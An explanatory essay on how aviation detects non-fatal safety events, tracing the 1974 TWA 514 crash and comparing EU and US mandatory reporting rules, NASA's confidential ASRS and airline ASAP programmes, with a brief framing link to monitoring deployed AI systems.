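# How aviation finds safety events that are not crashes, and what could carry over to AI deployment

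## Why look for events that did no visible harm?

Aviation safety reporting is how airlines, regulators and investigators learn of dangerous events on flights that ended normally. A crew may misunderstand an instruction from air traffic control, approach the runway too fast or pass too close to another aircraft, and still arrive on time. Most such events leave no trace unless somebody reports them or a machine records them. The American system for voluntary reports grew out of a 1974 accident near Washington, which also illustrates most of the difficulties in learning about these events. Companies that release AI systems to the public face a related problem, because these systems can fail without the user or the company noticing.

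### The approach to Dulles

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington National Airport, diverted to Dulles because high crosswinds had stopped landings at National. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates accidents, reconstructed the descent in its *Aircraft Accident Report, Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975). The controller cleared the flight for an approach to runway 12 when it was at 7,000 feet and 44 nautical miles from the airport, without giving an altitude limit. The captain took the clearance as permission to descend straight to 1,800 feet.

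That figure came from the approach chart, which had two drawings. The side view showed 1,800 feet six miles from the airport and no altitude further out. The view from above gave 3,400 feet as the minimum until an intersection called Round Hill, about 18 miles out. The captain noticed the 3,400-foot minimum on the way down, discussed it with his crew, and decided that the clearance overrode it. The aircraft hit the west slope of Mount Weather at about 1,670 feet, some 25 miles short of Dulles. All 92 people on board died.

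About six weeks earlier, another crew had made the same mistake in the same place. The NTSB did not name the airline, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control, later identified it as United in *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*. The United crew descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out, before Round Hill, and landed without incident. They had narrowly missed the mountaintop, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). They discovered the error only when they reviewed the chart on the ground.

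They then told their airline. In January 1974 it had started a programme that let pilots report safety problems anonymously, and it had promised not to punish anyone for what it learned that way. The airline contacted the FAA's tower at Dulles, and its representative came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles out and would watch the flights on radar when other duties allowed. It asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and all read it correctly. It concluded that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA. It sent its own crews a notice reminding them, among other things, that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own, but pilots at other airlines did not receive it.

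The company's check with its pilots was a natural step, but it could easily have missed the problem with the chart. Suppose that one pilot in fifty would misread the chart in flight. If the airline asked five pilots, the chance that all five would read it correctly is about 90%. These pilots were also examining the chart because somebody had asked them to, not reading it during a diversion in turbulence and cloud. From inside a single airline, a chart that would mislead a small share of crews looked like one crew's mistake.

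Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers did not report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment, and the FAA had no formal system for reporting unsafe procedures around airports. The Board called it "most unfortunate" that nobody had been able to report and investigate the October event freely, since an investigation might have led to a warning across the industry. The FAA writes, more cautiously, that wider distribution of the warning might have prevented the crash.

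That caution is right, because much of the information had already been shared. TWA, which later lost the aircraft, had written to the FAA on 1 July 1970 about approach clearances without an altitude and called the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA replied that it was studying the problem. In December it told controllers to guard against misinterpretation, but it cancelled the notice the following June. The US Air Force also raised the ambiguity. At the hearing, FAA witnesses said they had not known of any potential misunderstanding. The Board rejected this on the evidence and listed the FAA's delay among the contributing factors. In 1974 the FAA and TWA still lacked proof that a crew had actually descended towards the mountain, which the October report contained. That report could well have persuaded the FAA to act where a letter about terminology had not, though nobody can be sure.

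### Accident, incident, occurrence

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) now distinguishes accidents from serious incidents. An accident is an event in the operation of an aircraft, between the time the first person boards for the flight and the time the last one leaves, in which somebody dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft takes structural damage that would normally need major repair, or the aircraft goes missing. Damage to one engine, a tyre or a wing tip does not qualify. A serious incident is an event that was not an accident but whose circumstances indicate that one was highly probable. The annex's examples include a flight under the crew's control that only marginally avoided the ground, which closely matches the United flight.

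The broadest term is occurrence. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) applies it to any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or that could do so if not corrected. Every accident and serious incident is therefore an occurrence, but most occurrences do no harm. A precursor is a type of occurrence that can lead to an accident if one or two more things go wrong. For TWA 514, the precursor was an early descent after an approach clearance, which needed only high ground under the flight path to become an accident.

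Crashes get counted because they leave wreckage and dead or injured people. Even an aircraft that vanishes over an ocean counts as an accident, because the definition includes missing aircraft. But a flight that descends too early and then lands normally looks like any other to the passengers and in the airline's schedule. For the October event to reach even one airline's safety office, the crew had to review the chart after landing, recognise what they had done, and trust a programme that was nine months old.

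About half an hour before the accident, a third airline crew approached Dulles from the northwest and received a clearance for the same approach. The pilot was uneasy at not being given an altitude, asked the controller for one, accepted a different approach under radar guidance and landed. The NTSB learned of this only because it reviewed how controllers had handled other traffic that day. Without the crash, the pilot's question would not have alerted anyone to the hazard.

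A method's detection rate is the share of actual events that it records. For airliner crashes, it is close to 100%. Nobody knew the rate for misread clearances in 1974, and nobody could have worked it out from the reports alone.

### What a year of crashes can reveal

The count of crashes is complete, but crashes are so rare that it is a poor guide to how safe flying currently is. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, reported eight fatal accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025, compared with seven in 2024 and an average of six over the past five years (IATA, 2026). The rate over 2021–2025 was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, according to TTR Weekly's *IATA releases 2025 Safety Report* (2026). At that rate, 38.7 million flights would produce about seven fatal accidents in an average year, and chance alone would often add or remove two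 or three. The rise from seven to eight is therefore no evidence that flying became less safe.

Even the direction of change depends on who is counting. *Авиапроисшествий стало меньше, но количество погибших выросло. Эксперт "РГ" объяснил парадокс* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Российская газета, reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, counted 85 accidents in 2025 and that the rate of fatal crashes fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million flights. IATA counted 51 accidents. The article is a second-hand account, but the gap suggests that the two bodies do not count the same things. When the totals are in single digits, including or excluding a handful of events can turn a rise into a fall.

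Collisions of the TWA 514 type are rarer still. The FAA credits ground proximity warning systems, which alert a crew when the aircraft is approaching terrain too fast, with helping to cut them from one in 3 million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. At current traffic, that is fewer than two a year worldwide. A regulator relying on these accidents would wait a very long time to learn whether crews had begun to misread clearances more often.

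The effect is sharper for a single airline. In this invented example, an airline makes 500,000 flights a year and its true risk is one fatal accident per 5 million flights, so it should expect one every ten years. About 3% of its approaches, or 15,000 a year, are unstable, meaning that they break set limits on speed, descent rate, alignment or configuration. The table shows what the airline should expect if both rates stay the same, grow by a tenth, or double.

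| Invented airline, 500,000 flights a year | Fatal accidents expected in a year | Chance of a year with no fatal accident | Unstable approaches expected in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.10 | 90.5% | 15,000 |
| A tenth worse | 0.11 | 89.6% | 16,500 |
| Twice as bad | 0.20 | 81.9% | 30,000 |

The third column follows from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare and independent events. If the expected number is *m*, the chance of seeing none is *e* to the power of −*m*. An airline whose flying has become twice as dangerous will still finish about four years in five without a fatal accident. A single crash would not settle whether the risk had doubled either, since the airline would have one in nearly 10% of years at the original risk and in about 18% at the doubled risk.

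The airline would need roughly ninety years of flying to detect, with ordinary statistical confidence, that its risk of a fatal accident had doubled. Over that time it would expect nine fatal accidents at its present risk and eighteen at double the risk. If it treated fifteen or more as proof of a change, it would raise a false alarm about 4% of the time and catch a real doubling about 79% of the time.

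A 10% increase in unstable approaches would be detectable within a year. If the approaches were independent of one another, chance would keep the yearly total within about 240 of 15,000 in 95% of years, and a 10% increase would add 1,500. Real approaches are not independent, because bad weather or a badly designed arrival route affects many flights at once, but the increase would stand out even if the chance variation were four times as wide. The European Union's occurrence-reporting law relies on the same reasoning when it states that accidents often follow earlier incidents and that learning only from accidents is of limited use for further improvement.

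### What the larger number does not settle

Frequent events also have weaknesses as a measure of safety. In the invented airline there are 150,000 unstable approaches for every fatal accident of any kind, and many fatal accidents have nothing to do with the approach. A fall in unstable approaches is not evidence about the risk of engine fires or mid-air collisions. It is good evidence about landing accidents only to the extent that unstable approaches lead to them, and an airline has to establish that link separately. A safety office that watches one precursor closely can also miss an increase in another.

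A total also needs a denominator, such as the number of flights, hours or landings, to give a rate. If the airline grows to 550,000 flights and records 16,500 unstable approaches, the total has risen by a tenth but the rate is still 3%. An airline can easily calculate this rate because it knows how many flights it made. Rates are harder to calculate for events such as misread approach clearances, because the denominator is the number of clearances that crews could have misread, and few people keep that figure.

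The detection rate is harder still. Suppose the invented airline relies on its pilots to report unstable approaches, and they report 2% of the 15,000, so the safety office receives 300 reports. The next year it runs a campaign to encourage reporting, the pilots report 4%, and it receives 600. The approaches are as safe as before, but a manager who treats the totals as a measure of danger would conclude that the danger had doubled, and might even drop the campaign. This cannot happen with crashes, because their detection rate hardly changes. For any less serious event, a change in the total may come from the flying or from the reporting, and the total alone is not enough to separate the two.

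Aviation now has three main channels through which evidence of such events reaches people who can act on it. Mandatory occurrence reports depend on a law that requires specified groups of people to report the events on a published list. Confidential reports, such as those NASA has received since 1976, depend on the reporter's trust that nobody will use the report against them. Flight data monitoring, the routine analysis of data from ordinary flights, depends on a recorder and on somebody deciding beforehand which readings deserve attention.

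The United flight of October 1974 shows how legal duty, trust and recorders differ as ways of finding events. A legal duty would have required the crew to report, but only once they knew what they had done. Trust brought the event to light at the time, but only the company and one control tower learned of it. A recorder would have shown the aircraft at 1,800 feet, 25 miles from the airport, even if the crew had never looked at the chart again.

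## Which events must be reported by law, and what does the list leave out?

In the European Union today, a captain who misread a clearance and narrowly missed a mountain, as the United crew did in October 1974, would be legally required to report it. The EU's occurrence-reporting regulation, which has applied since 15 November 2015, names the people who must report. A companion act, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015), lists the events they must report, including a near collision with terrain, an unsafe clearance from air traffic control, and a misunderstood radio message that endangered or could have endangered the aircraft.

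### From the cockpit to the European database

Individuals as well as companies have a duty to report. On a flight, the captain must report, or the next crew member in the chain of command if the captain cannot. The duty also covers engineers who design, build or maintain aircraft, the person who signs an aircraft back into service, air traffic controllers, airport safety staff, technicians who look after navigation equipment, and ground crews who fuel, load, de-ice or tow aircraft. First officers and flight attendants normally don't have to report, but they can use the voluntary system that every airline must run alongside the mandatory one.

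The flying section of the 2015 list has 73 entries. Some are dramatic, such as a fire or a loss of control. Others happen during ordinary work, including any rejected take-off, a hard landing, a bird strike, a stall warning, and crew fatigue that could affect safety. Every resolution advisory must be reported, even if the other aircraft was not dangerously close. Owners of small aircraft have a shorter list, which includes a near collision only if the pilot had to make an emergency manoeuvre to avoid it.

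Suppose an airliner's collision-avoidance system instructs the crew to climb at noon on 1 March. The table follows the report of this event, assuming that everyone takes the full time the regulation allows and that the national authority enters the report in its database on 10 March.

| Step | Limit in the regulation | Latest date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The captain reports to the airline | 72 hours after becoming aware of the event | 4 March |
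| The airline reports to the national authority | 72 hours after becoming aware of the event | 7 March |
| The authority enters the report in the national database | None | 10 March (assumed) |
| The airline sends a first analysis and any planned action, if it has found a risk | 30 days after the captain's report | 3 April |
| The authority passes the report to the European Central Repository | 30 days after entering it | 9 April |
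| The airline sends its final analysis, where the rules require one | In principle, three months after the captain's report | 4 June |

A captain may miss the first deadline only in exceptional circumstances. Organisations certified or approved directly by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) report to EASA instead of a national authority, with the same deadlines.

The airline must also put a risk classification on the report. The authority reviews it, changes it if necessary and endorses it, using a scheme common to all member states. The classification is meant to identify single events that need quick action and to show, across many reports, where the main risks lie. The regulation required the Commission to develop the scheme by May 2017, but the two acts that set it up date from 2020 and 2021, according to *Introduction to Occurrence Reporting* (Poralla, 2026), a presentation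 by an EASA risk manager. The duty to classify could not begin until both were in force, so for more than five years after 2015 authorities collected reports without a common way of ranking them.

If the airline's analysis reveals a safety problem, the airline must correct it, check that the correction works, and tell its staff. An authority that finds the correction inadequate must ensure that the airline does more. In 1974 nobody outside United had the power to do this, because the airline had closed the matter with a notice to its crews.

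The repository would also have made the report of the October event available beyond one company and one control tower. Aviation authorities and accident investigators throughout the Union have full online access to it, and EASA's *European Coordination Centre for Accident and Incident Reporting Systems (ECCAIRS) 2* describes the common software and vocabulary that make reports from different countries comparable. Other airlines have no direct access. They must ask for information, and what they receive is normally either about their own operations or stripped of identifying details. A second airline flying the same approach would therefore depend on an official noticing the hazard and passing on a warning.

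### What protects the person who reports

The captain in the example may have caused the advisory, perhaps by climbing through the altitude that the controller had assigned. The legal duty to report would then require the captain to confess a mistake, and the regulation is meant to make that tolerable. It defines just culture as one in which front-line staff are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated.

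The employer may not penalise the captain on the basis of the report. The state must not start proceedings over an unintended breach that it learned of only because somebody reported it. If disciplinary or administrative proceedings go ahead on other evidence, nobody may use the report against the captain or anyone else it mentions. Inside the airline, only designated staff should see names, unless an investigation makes wider access absolutely necessary. The national database must never contain names.

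These protections have limits. If the controller's radar also recorded the climb, the report was not the authority's only source, so the authority could start proceedings, though it still could not use the captain's own account in them. National criminal law takes precedence over the ban on proceedings, and third parties can still sue if national law allows it. Member states may give stronger protection than the regulation does, so how well a captain is protected depends partly on the country.

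The rules on keeping names confidential have no exception for bad conduct. The protections against penalties, proceedings and use of the report as evidence do not apply to wilful misconduct. They also do not apply when someone shows a manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk and a profound failure to take the care the situation plainly required, and this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. Misreading a chart would fall far short of this threshold, but deliberately descending below the minimum altitude with no runway in sight might meet it.

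Airlines must write these principles into internal rules after consulting staff representatives, and each country must have a body that employees can complain to, without penalty, if an airline breaks its promise. But these arrangements don't make clear to a pilot in advance how a prosecutor would interpret the exceptions.

Member states must also set penalties for breaches of the regulation, and its preamble says that people who deliberately fail to report an event should lose their protection if somebody else's report names them. But an authority can only punish failures to report that it finds out about. A captain who knows that a controller saw the same event therefore has a strong reason to report it. When only the crew knows, the legal duty adds little incentive beyond the crew's trust in the airline.

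### Why the United States narrowed its rule

The American rule on notifying the NTSB is much shorter. The federal regulation, *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (eCFR), requires aircraft operators to notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of twelve numbered groups of serious incidents. These include a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls, and an airliner landing on a taxiway. After an incident, the operator files a written report only if the NTSB asks for one.

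The lists differ in length partly because they serve different purposes. The NTSB investigates individual events and may need to send someone the same day. *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (NTSB, 2010) explains that the Board had sometimes learned of catastrophic engine failures too late and lost critical evidence as a result. American airlines also report certain failures to the FAA within 24 hours under separate rules. In Europe, accidents and serious incidents fall under both the investigation regulation and the occurrence-reporting regulation. Comparing the two lists therefore does not measure how much the US and Europe each collect overall.

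The wording of a reporting rule can change which resolution advisories must be reported. In 2008 the NTSB proposed that operators notify it whenever an aircraft on an instrument flight plan had to take corrective or evasive action to keep a safe distance from another. It also wanted notice of every resolution advisory in class A airspace, the high-altitude airspace where separation rules are strict. Five commenters feared an unmanageable number of reports, and four thought the proposal would in effect cover all advisories.

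The Board's 2010 rule narrowed the first part, requiring operators to notify the Board only if following the advisory was necessary "to avert a substantial risk of collision". The Board wanted to exclude advisories that carried no such risk, for example on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. It did not accept a large volume of reports as a good reason to avoid collecting them, since a surprising number of serious encounters would itself be a safety problem. It conceded that "substantial" was somewhat subjective and offered signs to look for, such as an instruction to use maximum vertical speed, a reversal from climb to descent, or two aircraft at the same height.

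The NTSB removed Class A advisories from the rule five years later. It had wanted these notices partly to learn how well the collision-avoidance equipment worked. In *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (2015), the NTSB reported that it had learned this from the notices and could meet its safety objective with fewer of them. The change also reduced the work for operators, and the pilots' union and airline associations supported it. Nobody submitted a negative comment, and the narrower rule took effect on 16 February 2016, according to AIN's *Class A Airspace ACAS Reporting Revised* (2016).

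The Board's reasoning is sound for finding encounters that deserve their own investigation, but less so for finding a hazard through repetition. If a departure route crossed an arrival route in a way that gave a hundred crews a year an advisory, and every crew judged that the risk of collision was not substantial, the NTSB would receive no notifications under its rule. A European authority would receive up to a hundred reports, which together would suggest a problem with the routes even though no single report would.

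Someone would still have to read the hundred reports and notice that they came from the same place. Commenters on the 2008 proposal had also argued that voluntary reports and flight data programmes could do the NTSB's job. The Board answered that those programmes removed identities and filtered the information, which made them useless for investigating a particular event. This is a good reason for the Board to have its own list, but it does not settle whether the list should be short.

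Under the European rule, the alarm itself triggers the duty to report, so a captain does not have to estimate how close the aircraft came to colliding. Under the US rule, someone has to make that estimate afterwards, and that person often has an interest in the answer. One commenter warned the NTSB that pilots might not report without the protection of a voluntary programme. The NTSB replied that it assumed good faith and did not intend to use the requirement to prompt enforcement action, which is much weaker than legal protection.

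### A rise in Australian stall warnings

A broad duty to report brings in many reports of harmless events, which makes the total hard to interpret. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates accidents, met this problem when it studied stall warnings. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and suddenly loses lift. Most airliners warn the crew before this happens, usually by shaking the pilot's control column.

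ATSB's *Stall warnings in high capacity aircraft* (2013) reviewed 245 reports from 2008 to 2012 involving aircraft with more than 38 seats or a payload above 4,200 kilograms. At least 169 reports (69%) concerned genuine warnings, and most of the others described faults in the warning system. Almost all the events were brief and low in risk. Only six warnings lasted longer than two seconds, and none led to a stall. But the ATSB classed 33 of the events as serious or higher-risk incidents, most of them on approach to landing, where a crew has little height to recover.

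The 245 reports were about 1% of the roughly 27,000 occurrences that the ATSB received for such aircraft over the same period. This is a share of reports, not flights, so it does not show how often crews got a stall warning. A specialist might need to search more than 5,000 reports a year from one country's larger aircraft to find seven serious stall warnings.

Stall-warning reports increased after 2009. The ATSB attributed the increase to more reporting by airlines and to its own better capture of all stall warnings and system faults. Earlier, it had mainly captured those that shook the control column. Of the 245 reports, 36 involved no shaking, so counting only those with shaking would have made the total about 15% smaller for the same flying. The ATSB also noted that reports of all kinds had been rising gradually, independently of growth in air traffic.

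The explanation is plausible, but a count of reports cannot confirm it. The mix of events offers a partial check. Crews are more likely to report a frightening event than a half-second vibration, so better reporting should add mostly mild events, while a real decline in safety should add serious ones too. But 33 serious events in five years is fewer than seven a year. If such events were independent, chance alone could easily produce anywhere from two to twelve in a year. Even if the true rate doubled, the yearly count would still fall within that range in more than 40% of years. A firmer test needs a record that does not depend on anyone deciding to report.

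Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, similarly monitors the number of occurrence reports in its annual safety review as an indicator of changes in safety culture, which means it treats the total partly as a measure of people's willingness to report. A fall in reports could therefore be a bad sign if it means that crews have stopped trusting the system.

### What never gets onto a form

The captain's 72 hours begin when the captain becomes aware of the event. The captain will almost certainly notice some events on the European list, because an alarm sounds or the crew acts, as when it rejects a take-off or declares an emergency. Others are mistakes that the crew may never discover, such as flying with the wrong altimeter setting or entering wrong figures into the navigation equipment. The list also includes loss of situational awareness, which is hard for a crew to recognise while it is happening.

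The regulation partly makes up for this by requiring several people to report the same event. A controller must report an aircraft that deviates from its clearance, so the authority can still learn of a mistake that the pilots missed. This works only if the controller was watching that aircraft and knew what it should have been doing, and no one breaks the law by failing to report an event that no one noticed.

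Borderline cases are another difficulty. Nine of the 73 entries on flying require the person reporting to judge whether the event endangered somebody or could have done so. Other entries are less precise than they seem. The list includes hard landings without giving a figure for how hard. An unstable approach is reportable if the crew continued it "against air operator stabilised approach criteria", so the same approach could be reportable at one airline and not at another with looser limits. A crew that abandons an unstable approach and climbs away has made the right decision and has nothing to report under that entry, but a safety office would still want to know how often crews have to do this.

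Rule-makers also leave things out on purpose. In 2010 the NTSB added an entry for cockpit screens going blank, a failure of newer aircraft. One commenter wanted flickering screens included, because flickering can be an early sign of a hardware or software fault. The Board agreed that flickering can be a warning sign, but decided that airline maintenance staff were best placed to deal with it. This keeps the list manageable, but the Board does not hear of the fault until more than half of the displays have failed.

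Hazards that nobody thought to list are the hardest gap to close. Lists usually grow after experience has shown what belongs on them, and new kinds of aircraft can be in service before that happens. The European regulation already covered drones in 2015, but in June 2026 Poralla still described a dedicated annex for them as coming soon. For hazards not yet listed, the regulation relies on a general entry for human performance that could have contributed to an accident, and on voluntary reports of anything that looks like a hazard. Airlines must forward those voluntary reports "in a timely manner" if they may involve a risk, but the regulation sets no deadline in hours.

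A hazard on the list can still go unreported if nobody recognises it. The chart for the Dulles approach would now fit the air navigation section's entry on misleading information from support services, which gives maps and charts as examples. But every pilot United asked in 1974 read the chart correctly, so the airline saw nothing misleading to report.

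## Why do pilots report their own mistakes to NASA?

A legal duty to report works poorly when the only person who knows about a mistake is the one who made it, so the United States also gives that person an incentive to report. Since April 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Anyone in aviation can send it a confidential report, and the FAA has agreed to treat people who do so more leniently.

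NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), a recent issue of the system's monthly newsletter, includes a report from a private pilot who was flying alone up the California coast. The pilot called air traffic control at least four times before reaching the airspace around Monterey airport, but nobody answered. The pilot then descended to 1,300 feet to pass beneath the outer ring of that airspace, turned to follow the shoreline, and strayed into the inner core, which reaches down to the ground. The intrusion covered half a mile and lasted about a minute, and no controller called.

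As far as the pilot could tell, nobody had noticed, but the pilot still admitted losing track of the boundary and choosing a poor route. The pilot also wrote that radio reception south of Carmel had been bad for years and suggested putting a relay station on a ridge there. A radar track would show the half mile flown inside the airspace, but not the unanswered calls.

### An agency that cannot punish

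The FAA opened a voluntary reporting programme on 30 April 1975, five months after the TWA 514 crash. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that contains the current rules, says the agency brought in NASA because it concluded that people would report more freely if a third party received the reports and kept the reporters anonymous. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and NASA began work the following April.

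The FAA pays for the system and grants the incentive to report, while NASA receives and analyses the reports, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. NASA cannot fine a pilot or suspend a licence. The FAA has promised not to ask for reports, and NASA has promised not to give them to the FAA. A federal regulation also bars the FAA from using the reports, or anything derived from them, to impose penalties, unless they concern crimes or accidents.

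The FAA states that nobody has breached confidentiality since NASA took over the reporting program. The FAA is not a neutral judge, but a pilot whose report had appeared in an enforcement case would have had good reason to complain publicly.

Several countries have built similar confidential schemes. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which has data to December 2023, lists the UK's CHIRP, begun in 1982, followed by schemes in Canada in 1985, Australia in 1988 and China in 2004. EASA has run one for Europe since 2015. CHIRP now also takes reports from people who fly drones. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *CHIRP Drone/UAS FEEDBACK Edition 16* (2026) announces a bulletin that includes a report headed "I forgot my Drone was in the sky", an event that other channels would probably have missed.

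### From the form to the database

NASA handles a report in the following order.

1. The report arrives by post, through NASA's website, or as an electronic copy from an airline's own reporting programme. NASA stamps it with the date and time.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days and decide how to process it. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. NASA sends any report of a crime to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and any report of an accident to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached.
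3. NASA gives every report a broad category and combines reports about the same event into one record.
4. Analysts choose some of the reports for detailed study. They may telephone the reporter to clear up a point.
5. They delete everything that could identify the reporter or anyone else in the account. NASA sends back the identification strip, which is the top part of the form with the reporter's name, address and time stamp, and keeps no copy.
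6. Analysts code the chosen reports in a standard vocabulary, and after a final check the records enter a public database.
7. NASA destroys the original reports, both paper and electronic.

If an analyst sees an urgent hazard during the first reading, NASA can warn the responsible organisation without waiting for the remaining steps.

After NASA returns the identification strip, the reporter holds the only proof of having filed. NASA no longer has the reporter's name, so nobody can force it to reveal who filed. It also cannot ask the reporter follow-up questions or tell whether two reports sent a year apart came from the same pilot.

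### What the reporter gets in return

As in Europe, the ban on using reports does not stop the authority from building a case on other evidence, such as radar and radio recordings. For this situation the FAA offers a waiver. It will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of the following are true:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct that shows the person to be unqualified or incompetent.
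- No FAA enforcement action has found that the person committed a violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when they became aware of it or should have.

The FAA may still find that the pilot committed a violation, and the pilot then could not get another waiver for five years. The number of reports a pilot has sent to NASA does not affect eligibility for the waiver. The ban on using reports is in a regulation, but the waiver is in the circular, and the FAA says there that the circular's contents do not have the force of law.

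The Monterey pilot's aircraft was broadcasting its position, so someone could have discovered the intrusion afterwards. With a strip stamped within the 10-day limit and a clean five-year record, the pilot would have avoided a fine and kept the licence. Pilots usually have to decide whether to report before they know if anyone noticed, so filing is an easy way to insure against a penalty.

Protection from penalties is probably not the only motive. Flight attendants, who have less to fear from FAA enforcement than pilots do, sent NASA 1,302 reports in February 2026. On a page about the limits of the data, the FAA acknowledges that some people file to reduce their culpability, but says this is becoming the exception as staff gain confidence in the system. That claim is hard to check because the reports are anonymous, and one filed for protection can look the same as one filed to get a radio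 blind spot fixed. A person can also file for both reasons.

### What the reports have changed

In its early days the system received about 400 reports a month. In 2023 it received 106,087, or about 408 every working day, according to NASA. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, and NASA had sent out more than 8,150 alerts.

An alert is a message, with all identities removed, to an organisation that can correct a hazard. Two alerts from 2023 show what happens when this works. One was about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport replied that it would enlarge the painted X on a closed area and move it closer to the runway. The other was about a ramp controller at Charlotte who had given a crew wrong taxi instructions, and the FAA replied that the airport was working with its ramp controllers on the problem.

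The other alert was about a radio beacon called Gipper, where aircraft sometimes wait by flying a loop called a holding pattern. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed the loop in different directions. The FAA office responsible confirmed the discrepancy and said the charts should be correct by 5 October 2023. A pilot or controller looking at only one of the charts could not have seen the problem.

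These replies are better evidence than NASA's own account of its influence because they came from the organisations that had to act. But NASA chose them as examples of success, and the Los Angeles and Gipper replies contain a promise of repair but no confirmation that it was made. NASA does not say what share of alerts led to a change.

In its anniversary newsletter, NASA also says that ASRS was key to the development of crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and challenge each other's errors. It says that ASRS contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential cockpit activity during critical phases of flight, and it traces the origins of the onboard collision-avoidance system partly to ASRS. These claims are plausible, but many people worked on each of these changes, and NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the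 reports have prevented.

Independent evidence is more limited. The US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009) describes ASRS as a valuable safety tool because of its alerts. But the audit covered a different reporting programme and did not test whether the alerts had led to repairs.

From 2014 to 2023 NASA received about 928,000 reports and sent 1,556 alerts, or roughly one alert for every 600 reports. A quarter of the alerts were about the condition and maintenance of airport facilities. This makes sense, because a worn marking has an owner who can repaint it, and one clear report is enough to prove that the marking is worn.

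Hazards that require a change to airspace are harder to fix. The newsletter with the Monterey report also includes one from an air traffic controller near New York. The controller had cleared a jet to approach Teterboro at 2,000 feet when the tower warned that a light aircraft was crossing the jet's path at the same height. Neither the controller nor the tower was in radio contact with the light aircraft, and the airspace rules did not require its pilot to call. The controller asked for the airspace to be redesigned, or at least for pilots to be required to call the tower, and wrote, "Controllers have been screaming about this for years." NASA can publish such a request and send it to the FAA, but it cannot make the FAA redraw the airspace because it has no power over anyone, which is also why reporters trust it.

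### Why the counts are not rates

The table compares the reports NASA received in two months of 2026.

| Reporter | February 2026 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline and air taxi pilots | 4,695 | 5,792 | +23% |
| General aviation (mostly private) pilots | 1,418 | 1,896 | +34% |
| Flight attendants | 1,302 | 2,022 | +55% |
| Military and other | 672 | 1,218 | +81% |
| Controllers | 266 | 432 | +62% |
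| Mechanics | 260 | 289 | +11% |
| Dispatchers | 233 | 343 | +47% |
| All reports | 8,846 | 11,992 | +36% |
| Alerts sent by NASA | 36 | 35 | −3% |

June has two more days than February, and more people fly in summer. That explains part of the increase, but it does not easily explain why reports from flight attendants rose five times as fast as reports from mechanics. The number of alerts barely changed. These figures do not show that flying was 36% more dangerous in June.

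The annual totals have the same problem. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic stopped much of the world's flying. Airlines can also choose to send NASA copies of their internal reports, so the total can jump when another airline connects its system, even if its pilots behave as before.

The deeper problem is that ASRS reporters select themselves. The National Research Council explained in *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) that valid statistical conclusions about a population require probability sampling, in which chance decides who is included. The FAA says that, besides the wish for protection, reporting depends on how serious an event seemed, how motivated different parts of the industry are, and whether people have heard of the system. The waiver probably attracts reports of rule violations that somebody else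 might have seen, such as a flight at the wrong altitude. It gives less reason to report a confusing checklist that led to no violation.

NASA's analysts then make a second selection, and only some reports go on to full coding and the public database. NASA does not publish the share in its briefing. In this invented example, crews misread 1,000 clearances in a year and report 5% of them, and analysts code 40% of those reports. Crews also enter a runway by mistake 200 times and report 20% of these, and analysts code half of the reports. Each type of event then produces 20 records in the database, although misread clearances happened five times as often.

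Reports can also be wrong, and NASA does not verify the accounts it publishes. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight data recorder. A report is good evidence that an event can happen and of how it looked to the person involved, but it is a poor measure of the event's size or frequency.

### Signed reports to the employer

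Many American pilots can also report to their own company through an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). ASAP began as a trial among one airline's pilots, and the FAA first published guidance in January 1997, according to its *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*. Seventy-three airlines were taking part by 2009. Mechanics, flight attendants and dispatchers can also have programmes.

The employee signs the report, and a committee of three reviews it, with one member each from the company, the union or employee group, and the FAA. Under the current rules, set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the committee tries to reach a decision that every member can accept, even if it is nobody's first choice. If the members cannot agree on a report that involves an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept the report.

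The committee must reject reports of reckless or intentional violations, events outside the employee's work, and anything that appears to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsehood. If it accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee. The committee can require extra training or counselling, which stays off the employee's official training record, but an employee who does not complete it satisfactorily loses the protection.

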